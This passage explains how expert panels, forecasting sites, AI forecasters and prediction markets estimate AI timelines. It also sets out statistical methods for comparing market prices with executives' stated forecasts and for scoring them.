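Amodei has promised to give evaluators access to Anthropic much like an employee's, and Altman has said OpenAI will do the same. These evaluators will see unreleased models but won't have shares to sell, so their timelines may be a better test of whether financial interest biases the executives' timelines. If the evaluators' dates match the executives', bias is a poor explanation for short timelines, but if they are consistently later, the gap is a rough measure of the bias. The comparison will be imperfect because people who choose to evaluate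 AI for a living also tend to expect a lot from it.

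## Expert panels and forecasting sites

Executives' timelines are hard to use because each comes from one person with something at stake and usually comes without a probability. Panel surveys reduce both problems, but their results depend on who answered, exactly what they were asked and how the organisers combined the answers.

### How a panel arrives at its number

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the first to survey the same AI experts every month. To recruit them, the Forecasting Research Institute listed about 4,000 highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Over the first three surveys, 339 experts answered at least once. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400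 members of the public.

Fewer than one in ten of the listed experts took part, so respondents may not be typical. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many worry about AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. The organisers gave less weight to answers from over-represented groups, and the main results barely changed. But weighting can only correct for traits the organisers can observe, so the results would still be biased if people who expect fast progress were more likely to respond than colleagues of the same age, employer and training.

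Most of the panel's published figures are medians. If five experts put the chance of a milestone at 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%, the median is 10% and the mean is 33%. One extreme answer can't move a median far, but a median can make a divided group look sceptical. Murphy and colleagues therefore report the spread as well. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while a quarter of experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more. Across all questions that allowed a range, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%.

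Experts earn $2,000 for a year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy. The prizes follow a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score to an honest answer. The Brier score is an example. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports r, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports r expects a score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The last term is zero only when r equals p, so someone who believes 30% and reports 50% expects 0.25 instead of 0.21. This incentive to report honestly is weak for distant questions, because nobody can award a prize for the accuracy of a 2040 forecast until 2040. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

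### Forecasts about drugs and health

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers that 277 experts gave between 18 August and 15 September 2025. One question was what percentage of the sales revenue from recently approved American drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. For 2040, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected more than half, and the most pessimistic quarter expected less than 10%.

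These answers can't be converted into a probability for a contract on the FDA's first approval of an AI-designed drug. An expert could be certain of an approval by 2030 and still answer 5%, because a few best-selling drugs bring in much of the industry's revenue. Someone will also have to decide which drugs AI "discovered" and whether the method existed before 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on a summer 2026 survey that asked experts for health forecasts under different assumptions about AI. It puts deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria at about 2.5 million in 2023. For 2050, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. Many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would make much difference in the near term,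 since poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high. Exchanges seldom offer conditional questions like these, partly because they have to refund every trader if the condition isn't met.

### The 23% that wasn't a probability

In its first survey, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The organisers asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, the one closest to what the heads of AI companies predict. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this figure as the average expert's probability that the rapid scenario would happen.

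In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal calculated how far apart the possible answers are. An expert might think that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel would declare progress rapid with 90% probability if it was and 20% if it wasn't. The chance that the panel declares it rapid is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%. The same calculation applies to a contract whose resolution source can make mistakes.

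The share of panelists who will choose "rapid" is another quantity, and how best to estimate it depends on the scoring rule. The best guess is the average of the possible shares (about 35% in titotal's example) if the organisers score by squared error, and the median (about 20%) if they score by absolute error. Few respondents would have worked this out mid-survey, and at least one superforecaster later admitted answering the wrong question.

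The organisers corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The error affects one of the 18 questions, and copies of the original still circulate. The organisers defended the design by arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that a panel vote produces an answer they can score. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but they could also have asked for each expert's own probability, as titotal suggests.

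Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to choose "slow progress".

### The panel's timelines in spring 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the organisers asked the panel about AGI directly. They defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed, and then gave a year, assuming that this happens.

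In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving. Assuming it does, the median expert put the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 80% and 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds at about 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers. The date is also later than a forecast of the technology alone would be, because the question requires a majority of the panel to recognise AGI.

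The organisers also asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software task an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was 18 minutes short of the experts' median forecast, with almost eight months of the year left.

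The longer forecasts also look too slow. The median expert gave AI a 50% chance of managing eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it the same chance by 2028. METR's May result is about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours, so AI would reach that length in autumn 2027 even if each doubling took a year. If AI took until 2030, each doubling would take about three years, although the best score had just doubled within three weeks.

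In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems would be 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Results outpaced most of the panel's near-term forecasts.

Panelists have revised their views modestly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

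### A tournament from 2022

LEAP is too new to have much of a record. Its organisers also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI actually achieved:

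| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad, those odds give Brier scores of 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, and the worst possible score is 1.

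Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, because experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, so their better forecasts on AI may owe as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of AI.

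Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, a trend line is easy to draw, so it is worth drawing one before consulting a panel on AI.

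The organisers had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but they found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

### Forecasts for 2025, one year ahead

Forecasters did much better when they looked only a year ahead. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Most had worked on or studied AI for five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

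| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
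| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because it combined errors that largely cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were far too low, and those made afterwards were somewhat too high.

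On Cybench, some forecasters seem not to have extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. Epoch AI found the miss on revenue most striking. The starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that even with a correct one, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion.

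Forecasters could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. About 77% of the ranges did, which is close to good calibration. But the figure was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and only 58% for revenue, so forecasters were overconfident about revenue, the measure with the least history. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on the research benchmarks than people who expected it later.

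### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus forecasters are volunteers who choose which questions to answer. Under the site's published method, its main figure, the Community Prediction, uses only each person's latest forecast. It ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. On yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction is the weighted median.

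When 100 people have made forecasts, the latest dozen carry about half the weight. The combined forecast can therefore change within hours of news, even if most people never update theirs. A handful of recent forecasters can also move it, much as a few orders can move the price of a thinly traded contract, though the forecasters can't profit from this directly.

Metaculus also has Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their accuracy and uses as a benchmark. It has people and AI systems forecast the same questions in a project called FutureEval and in a seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup.

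### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that in October 2025 superforecasters still led the best AI models by 0.017 Brier points on ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasting. If the trend continued, AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. Metaculus (2026) said in February that its Pro Forecasters were ahead of AI, which might pass them by mid-2027.

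Both dates now look late. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. That month, Metaculus forecasters gave an AI a 15% chance of winning the summer Metaculus Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI won it on 5 September, and other AIs took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Humans had taken the top two places in the spring.

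Some developers have also made money. One of the people behind the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. Developers who lost their stakes get less publicity, so this result is weak evidence of how the average system performs.

Good Judgment, which organises superforecasters for paying clients, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered mostly alone and had little chance to update, although research shows that teams do better. The institute had listed the age of these scores among its caveats. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, and its objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and machines competed live. However, the Cup had only about fifty questions, so luck could have strongly affected the results. Telling the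 Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Together, the results support rough parity between people and machines on short-term questions, with the machines improving faster.

Good Judgment also asks whether AI systems forecast or just copy the market. ForecastBench takes half its questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a RAND forecasting site, and shows forecasters the current price. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. In a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system matched the market and cited market prices as its main evidence, while superforecasters had beaten the market.

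*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices that forecasters had seen, and 442 were significantly less accurate than those prices. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, on an index where answering 50% to every question scores 50. When given the price, they scored 68.1, but repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Cassi's system scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price, scored 75.6. These were the only two entries with reasonably good evidence of adding something to the price. Someone who already has a price from a busy market therefore gains little from an ordinary chatbot's estimate.

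AI forecasters do worst at predicting AI progress, the subject that matters most for this comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that both AI and human superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI did so within months. Top forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly. This works for elections and wars but has repeatedly failed for AI, where capabilities grow exponentially. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute has nonetheless used a group of AI models since September to publish weekly estimates of catastrophic risk, including risk from AI. It presents these estimates as a supplement to human panels.

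### Errors that panels and markets share

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error of n people is then

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 339 forecasters' errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average error is 0.302σ², about what three independent forecasters would achieve. Adding another thousand experts would barely reduce it. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but the correlation is probably high for AI forecasts because forecasters read the same news and extend or distrust the same trends.

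The four AI outcomes in the 2022 table all depended on language models improving quickly, so missing all four was closer to one mistake than to four. Some specialists told Astral Codex Ten that forecasters may have been unlucky once and could overestimate AI progress next time. The panel's near-term forecasts in late 2025 and spring 2026 weaken that defence, because forecasters had seen the earlier misses and again underestimated the pace of progress.

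Traders could easily make the same mistake, since they rely on the same public evidence. Their mistake would be harder to detect because the best-known AI contracts, on the Olympiad, were settled according to conditions about open-source code and formal proof that had little to do with how good AI was. Agreement between a panel and a market is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because superforecasters and AI systems both look at market prices, and developers then use AI systems to trade.

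Ambiguous wording harms both prediction markets and expert panels, but markets have some protection against it. A trader who reads the rules carefully can profit by trading against those who haven't, and these trades push the price towards the contract's expected payout under the rules. Panelists who misread a question can skew the median, and no one profits from correcting the error.

Other errors affect only markets or only surveys. Panelists don't tie up money until 2040, pay a spread or need a trading partner, so surveys have no equivalent of the no-profit band around a long-dated price. Nobody can shift the median of 300 experts by spending a few dollars. But each panelist counts about the same however much they know, while a trader with better information can bet more. Survey answers also go out of date. Experts who answered before METR's result of 8 May could not revise their forecasts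 until the organisers asked again, whereas a trader or a Metaculus user could have responded the same day.

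## Methods for comparing a market price with a stated timeline

A company's chief scientist says there is a 50% chance of some milestone by 2030, and a contract on something similar trades at 36 cents. The two may not disagree at all, since they can refer to different events, different deadlines or different days. A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Match the event, the deadline and the resolution source.
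2. Take both forecasts on the same day.
3. Turn the price into a range of probabilities.
4. Turn the statement into a cumulative curve, and write down the assumptions.
5. Compare the two at dates they share.

### Matching the event, the deadline and the source

Translating a statement into a contract's terms is easier than the reverse, because the exchange writes down the contract's rules, while a speaker's meaning is often imprecise. Suppose a reader thinks the contract would pay 80% of the time if the milestone arrives and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The scientist's 50% forecast then corresponds to a price of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5 cents. If the 80% is changed to 50%, the price falls to 27.5 cents.

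Converting the price into a probability of the milestone magnifies such mistakes. At a price of 36 cents, the first guess implies a (0.36 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 41% chance of the milestone, and the second implies 69%.

A deadline of "by 2030" can mean the end of 2029 or the end of 2030, so the reader has to choose one or work through both.

Forecasts may not be comparable even when the questions are worded identically. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report by political scientists who monitor American democracy, compared forecasts by Metaculus users and three AI systems on the same questions. One was whether a senior military leader on active duty would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post by the end of 2026. Metaculus users put the probability at 7%, while two of the AI systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, put it at 100% and 99%. Those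 two systems had found that the event had already happened. A former vice admiral had filed to run for Congress in January, less than six months after leaving active duty, which met the question's criteria. Metaculus then settled the question as "yes".

### Taking both forecasts on the same day

Exchanges keep price histories, so a reader can look up the price on the day of the statement. The best price to use is the one just before the statement became public, because traders may have reacted to the statement afterwards.

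A forecast has an advantage if it is made later or can build on the forecast it is compared with. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* reports that, one day before companies announced their earnings, Polymarket's prices pointed to the right outcome 78% of the time, compared with 62% for analysts. But the contracts were about whether a company would beat the analysts' forecast, so traders started from the analysts' numbers and could add any later news.

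Even careful comparisons can use forecasts from different dates. According to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), the AI system Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, the political scientists had until 27 July, and the Metaculus figures date from 11 August, eight weeks after Mantic's.

When dates can't be matched, a reader can at least remove the effect of time running out. This uses the hazard, the chance that an event happens in the next period if it hasn't happened yet. Bright Line Watch assumed a constant hazard and converted each forecast into the equivalent risk over 100 days. If d days remain and the forecast is p, that risk is

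1 − (1 − p)^(100/d)

On 11 August, with 142 days left in the year, Metaculus gave a 45% chance that the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure. Assuming a constant daily risk, that equals a 34% chance over 100 days. A forecaster who assumed the same daily risk all year would have given about 78% on 1 January, and the forecast would have fallen to 45% only because less time remained.

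The assumption fails when events follow a calendar, so Bright Line Watch left out seven questions tied to the election cycle. The same exclusion makes sense for a drug that has an FDA decision date.

### From a price to a range

Suppose that at the end of 2026 an exchange lists two contracts on the scientist's milestone, and the scientist agrees that the contracts' rules define the milestone. For "yes" by the end of 2028, the best bid is 17 cents and the best ask is 23. For "yes" by the end of 2029, the best bid is 33 cents and the best ask is 39. The midpoints, read as probabilities, are 20% and 36%.

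The spread and the no-profit band turn each midpoint into a range. If d is today's value of a dollar paid at settlement, a trader expects to profit only if they put the probability below 1 − (1 − bid)/d or above ask/d. If tying up money costs 4.5% a year, the range is 9% to 25% for the first contract and 24% to 45% for the second.

A reader can instead recalibrate the midpoints using the exchange's past record. Also adjusting for the cost of waiting would count that cost twice, because it already affected the prices in the record.

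Contracts on rival outcomes need one more adjustment, since their prices often add up to more than a dollar. On the eve of the 2020 US election, PredictIt's prices for Wisconsin were 70 cents for the Democrat and 33 cents for the Republican. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2021) divides each price by their total, $1.03, which gives the Democrat a 68% probability of winning. The same adjustment works for a set of contracts on which company will have the best AI model.

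### What a ladder of contracts implies

Contracts on the same event with successive deadlines form a ladder, and their prices are points on a cumulative curve. The hazard between two deadlines is the rise in probability divided by the probability that was left:

hazard = (F₂ − F₁)/(1 − F₁)

If F₁ is the chance that a milestone arrives by the earlier deadline and F₂ the chance by the later one, the hazard between the deadlines is (F₂ − F₁)/(1 − F₁). With 20% by the end of 2028 and 36% by the end of 2029, the hazard for 2029 is 0.16/0.80 = 20%, meaning that a milestone that hasn't arrived by the end of 2028 has a 20% chance of arriving during 2029. The first price covers two years, which is equivalent to about 10.6% a year, so traders expect the yearly chance to nearly double.

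Small errors in prices cause large errors in the hazard. If each price could be off by 3 cents, the hazard for 2029 could be anywhere from 13% to 27%. If a later deadline has a lower price, the hazard is negative, which means at least one price is wrong.

The June prices on the breast-cancer drug gedatolisib show why assuming a constant hazard can mislead. They imply that, if the FDA had not already approved the drug, the chance of approval was 42% in July, about 13% a month in August and September, and 7% a month in the autumn. The probability was concentrated around the expected decision date, as it would be for a scheduled AI model launch.

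### From a statement to a curve

"50% by 2030" fixes one point, and the reader has to supply the rest of the curve. One convenient family of curves is

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−(t/m)^k)

where t is the time in years since the statement, m is the time at which the probability reaches 50%, and k sets the shape. With k = 1 the hazard is constant. With k = 2 it grows in proportion to the time elapsed. A constant hazard suits a milestone that depends on one insight that could come at any moment, such as a proof. A rising hazard suits progress that builds up over years.

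Suppose the scientist spoke at the end of 2026 and meant the end of 2030, so m is 4 years.

| By the end of | Contract midpoint | Range from the price | Statement, constant hazard | Statement, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | none | none | 16% | 4% |
| 2028 | 20% | 9% to 25% | 29% | 16% |
| 2029 | 36% | 24% to 45% | 41% | 32% |
| 2030 | none | none | 50% | 50% |
| 2034 | none | none | 75% | 94% |

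At both dates with a contract, the market midpoint lies between the probabilities given by the two readings of the scientist's statement, so the scientist is more optimistic than the market on one assumption and less optimistic on the other. Only one disagreement remains after allowing for the range of probabilities consistent with each price. A constant hazard gives 29% by the end of 2028, which is above the range for that date.

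The result changes if the scientist meant the end of 2029. The statement then implies a 50% probability by that date, compared with the contract's 36%, and a 27% or 37% probability by the end of 2028, depending on the assumption. The scientist's estimate is above the market's on either assumption.

A second number from the speaker would resolve most of this uncertainty. If the scientist also gave a 20% chance by the end of 2028, k would have to be about 1.6, and the curve would reach 35% by the end of 2029, almost exactly the market's figure. An interviewer who wants a usable forecast should ask for two dates, with a probability for each. A speaker who thinks the milestone may never arrive should also say how likely that is, since both curves approach 100% over time.

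The same formula can update an old statement. Suppose someone said "50% by the end of 2030" in January 2026. If the milestone didn't arrive that year and they have learned nothing else since, they should now say 43% under a constant hazard and 49% under a rising one.

Comparing probabilities at a given date is better than comparing median dates. The ladder in the example stops at 36%, so it has no median. Extending the 20% hazard would put the median in early 2031, but that date would depend as much on the extrapolation as on the prices.

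### Scoring once the outcome is known

The simplest test for several matched questions is paired scoring, which means subtracting one forecaster's Brier score from the other's on each question and averaging the differences. This removes most of the effect of question difficulty because both forecasters answered the same questions.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It ranges from minus infinity to 0, and higher is better. It penalises forecasters who were nearly certain and wrong much more than the Brier score does. Superforecasters gave an AI gold medal at the Olympiad a 2.3% chance, and experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores are similar, at 0.95 and 0.84, but their logarithmic scores are −3.8 and −2.5. *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017) found that the logarithmic score heavily penalised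 the Princeton Election Consortium and HuffPost for giving probabilities close to 100%. The best score to use depends on what the forecast is for. Someone insuring against unlikely events should care about the difference between 1% and 5%, which has little effect on the Brier score.

The analyst must choose the curve before the outcome is known. If the milestone in the example arrives in mid-2029, the answer is "no" for the end of 2028 and "yes" for the end of 2029. The market's two Brier scores then add up to 0.45. The scientist's add up to 0.44 with a constant hazard and 0.48 with a rising one, so an analyst who picked the curve afterwards could make either forecast score better.

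Questions of the form "by 2030" can also bias scoring, since they can settle as "yes" early but usually can't settle as "no" until the deadline. By August 2026, eleven of the 37 events that Bright Line Watch was tracking for 2025–2026 had happened, and the rest were open. Scoring only the settled questions at that point would have made a forecaster who said 100% to everything look perfect. Grading AI forecasts for 2030 in 2027 by looking only at the milestones already reached would create the same problem. Scoring every question at a date chosen in advance avoids this, with an event that hasn't happened by then counted as a "no" for that date.

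### The trader's test

Another way to compare two forecasters is to check whether betting on one's probabilities at the other's prices would have made money. If a forecaster gives a probability p and the price is π, a trader who follows the forecaster buys "yes" when p is above π and "no" when p is below π.

Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, preferred this test because a daily Brier score can reward a flaw in a model. In 2024 Nate Silver's model, Silver Bulletin, allowed for the bump in the polls that usually follows a party convention. When Kamala Harris's polls stayed flat, the model's probability for Trump rose for two weeks and then fell back, while market prices did not follow, as Crane and Strumpf describe. Trump won, so the temporary rise improved the model's average score. But a trader who bet on Trump when the model's probability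 peaked would have found a few weeks later that the model no longer supported the bet.

The two tests are closely related. If the trader buys p − π contracts, so that a negative number means "no", then on every question

Brier advantage = 2 × profit − (p − π)²

where the Brier advantage is how much lower the forecaster's score is than the market's. A forecaster can therefore make money and still have the worse score. Suppose events priced at 50 cents happen 65% of the time, and the forecaster gives them 90%. The trader makes 6 cents per question on average, but the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.29, compared with the market's 0.25. The forecaster had seen something that the traders missed and had overreacted to it. The trader's test can detect that the forecaster has useful information, while the Brier score is a better guide to whose number to use.

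Crane and Strumpf ran a version of the test in which the trader bought one contract a day in each race. A trader who followed the poll-based models against Kalshi's prices lost 92 cents to a full dollar per dollar staked on the national race, and 50 to 83 cents in the battleground states. Returns were close to zero in the Senate races. In the House districts, where Kalshi's trading was very thin, a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's model made 58 cents per dollar. These returns exclude fees. The national result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the trader bet on the same outcome every day for a month.

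FutureSearch has run the test with real money by betting on Kalshi wherever its AI disagrees with the market price. Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio had gained 6% since June. Unlike a simulated return, this gain includes the cost of finding someone to trade with, but three months is a short record.

### How many questions it takes

Whether a gap in average Brier scores is real depends on its size, the number of questions and how much the paired differences vary. If the differences have standard deviation s and the true gap is δ, the number of independent questions needed is

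n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s/δ)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of declaring a nonexistent gap at or below 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80% power). For a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15, n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.02)², or about 440 questions.

A gap of 0.02 is realistic, since superforecasters led the best AI model by about that much on ForecastBench in October 2025. With the same standard deviation, a comparison on 100 questions would reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.042, and one on 13 questions only gaps of at least 0.12. In spring 2026, Metaculus (2026) compared professional forecasters with 173 AI systems on 297 scored questions, enough to detect a gap of about 0.024. Few if any sets of matched AI milestones contain nearly that many questions.

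Checking the results repeatedly makes a false finding more likely. An analyst who tests for a gap at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as one looks significant, will wrongly find a gap about 14% of the time instead of 5%. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) presents a confidence interval for the average difference in scores that stays valid however often the analyst checks and whenever they stop. The method was tested on baseball and weather forecasts, but it would also suit a comparison that runs for years as milestones come due.

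When many forecasters are compared with a market price, some will probably look better by luck. If 527 forecasters were all exactly as good as the market, about 26 would appear better at the 5% level. Dominus allowed for this when testing ForecastBench's entries and found that none beat the market price. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the same warning about ranking individual people and AI systems.

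### Why AI milestones are far from independent

The formula assumes independent questions, but daily forecasts of one event are far from independent. Sethi and colleagues' 2021 study compared The Economist's model with PredictIt's prices using more than 2,800 forecasts from each, but these covered only 13 states. The overall Brier scores were 0.1523 for the model and 0.1539 for the market. On the eve of the election, the model gave Joe Biden a 97% chance in Wisconsin, which he won by fewer than 21,000 votes. If he had lost, the model's average score for that day would have been about 0.07 worse, roughly 45 times the overall gap between the model and the market.

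The 13 states weren't independent either, since they voted in the same election. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who worked on The Economist's 2024 model, discussed the later study by Sethi's group, *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025), in a blog post of the same title. He called the 2024 election "a sample of size 1", however many daily forecasts there were.

AI milestones share causes in the same way. If language models improve faster than expected, benchmark scores, contest results and product launches all tend to arrive early, and anyone who expected fast progress wins on all of them at once. Contracts in a ladder, which cover the same milestone with successive deadlines, overlap even more, because a milestone reached in 2027 settles the 2028, 2029 and 2030 contracts together.

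Correlated questions add little information, just as correlated forecasters do. If the paired differences on any two questions had a correlation of only 0.1, 440 questions would be worth about 10 independent ones, and no number of questions could be worth more than 10. Adding questions on elections, the weather or sport would raise the effective number, but it would also change what the comparison measures. Forecasters who did well on most subjects have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so a good overall record might hide poor forecasting on AI.

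### What a reader can say before the outcome

Many forecasts can't be scored for years, but a reader can already check whether a set of them is coherent. A narrow event can't be more likely than a broader one that contains it, so the chance that OpenAI announces AGI can't exceed the chance that at least one company does.

The probability that two events both happen should equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. In Bright Line Watch's survey, political scientists gave a 79% chance that prosecutors would file charges if the Justice Department announced an investigation of a leading opposition figure in 2027 or 2028. They put the chance of both at 39%, which implies a chance of about 49% for the announcement. For two AI systems, the chance of both came to 34% and 36%. A forecast can fail this check because the forecaster misread the question, and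 the report found that FutureSearch had ignored the condition in at least one of its explanations.

Someone can keep postponing a date and still be consistent. If the hazard is constant, as it may be when the milestone depends on a lucky insight, each year without the event moves the median back by exactly a year. Under the rising hazard in the example, a year without the event moves it back by only about six weeks, so someone who describes steady, cumulative progress but postpones the date by a year every year is inconsistent.

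Offers to bet can also help, mainly because the two sides have to agree on how to define the milestone and who will judge it. A bet at even odds shows only which side of 50% each person is on, so bets at several odds are more informative. Refusing to bet means little when the stakes are small or the wait is long. In the example, the scientist's probability for the milestone by the end of 2029 is between 32% and 41%. Trading is worthwhile only for someone whose estimate is below 24% or above 45%, so even a sincere scientist would have no reason to trade.

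Selection affects which market prices and which stated timelines are available to compare. Exchanges list questions that attract bettors. According to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), a story usually has to be big before its market draws enough traders to give a useful probability. Executives choose which forecasts to volunteer, and journalists tend to quote the boldest. A list of famous predictions therefore over-represents people who were strikingly right or wrong. A fair sample would start from every forecast a person made in a fixed period.

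ForecastBench has a related problem. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that AI systems now answer entirely different questions from the ones superforecasters were scored on. The benchmark adjusts for question difficulty to compensate, and its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

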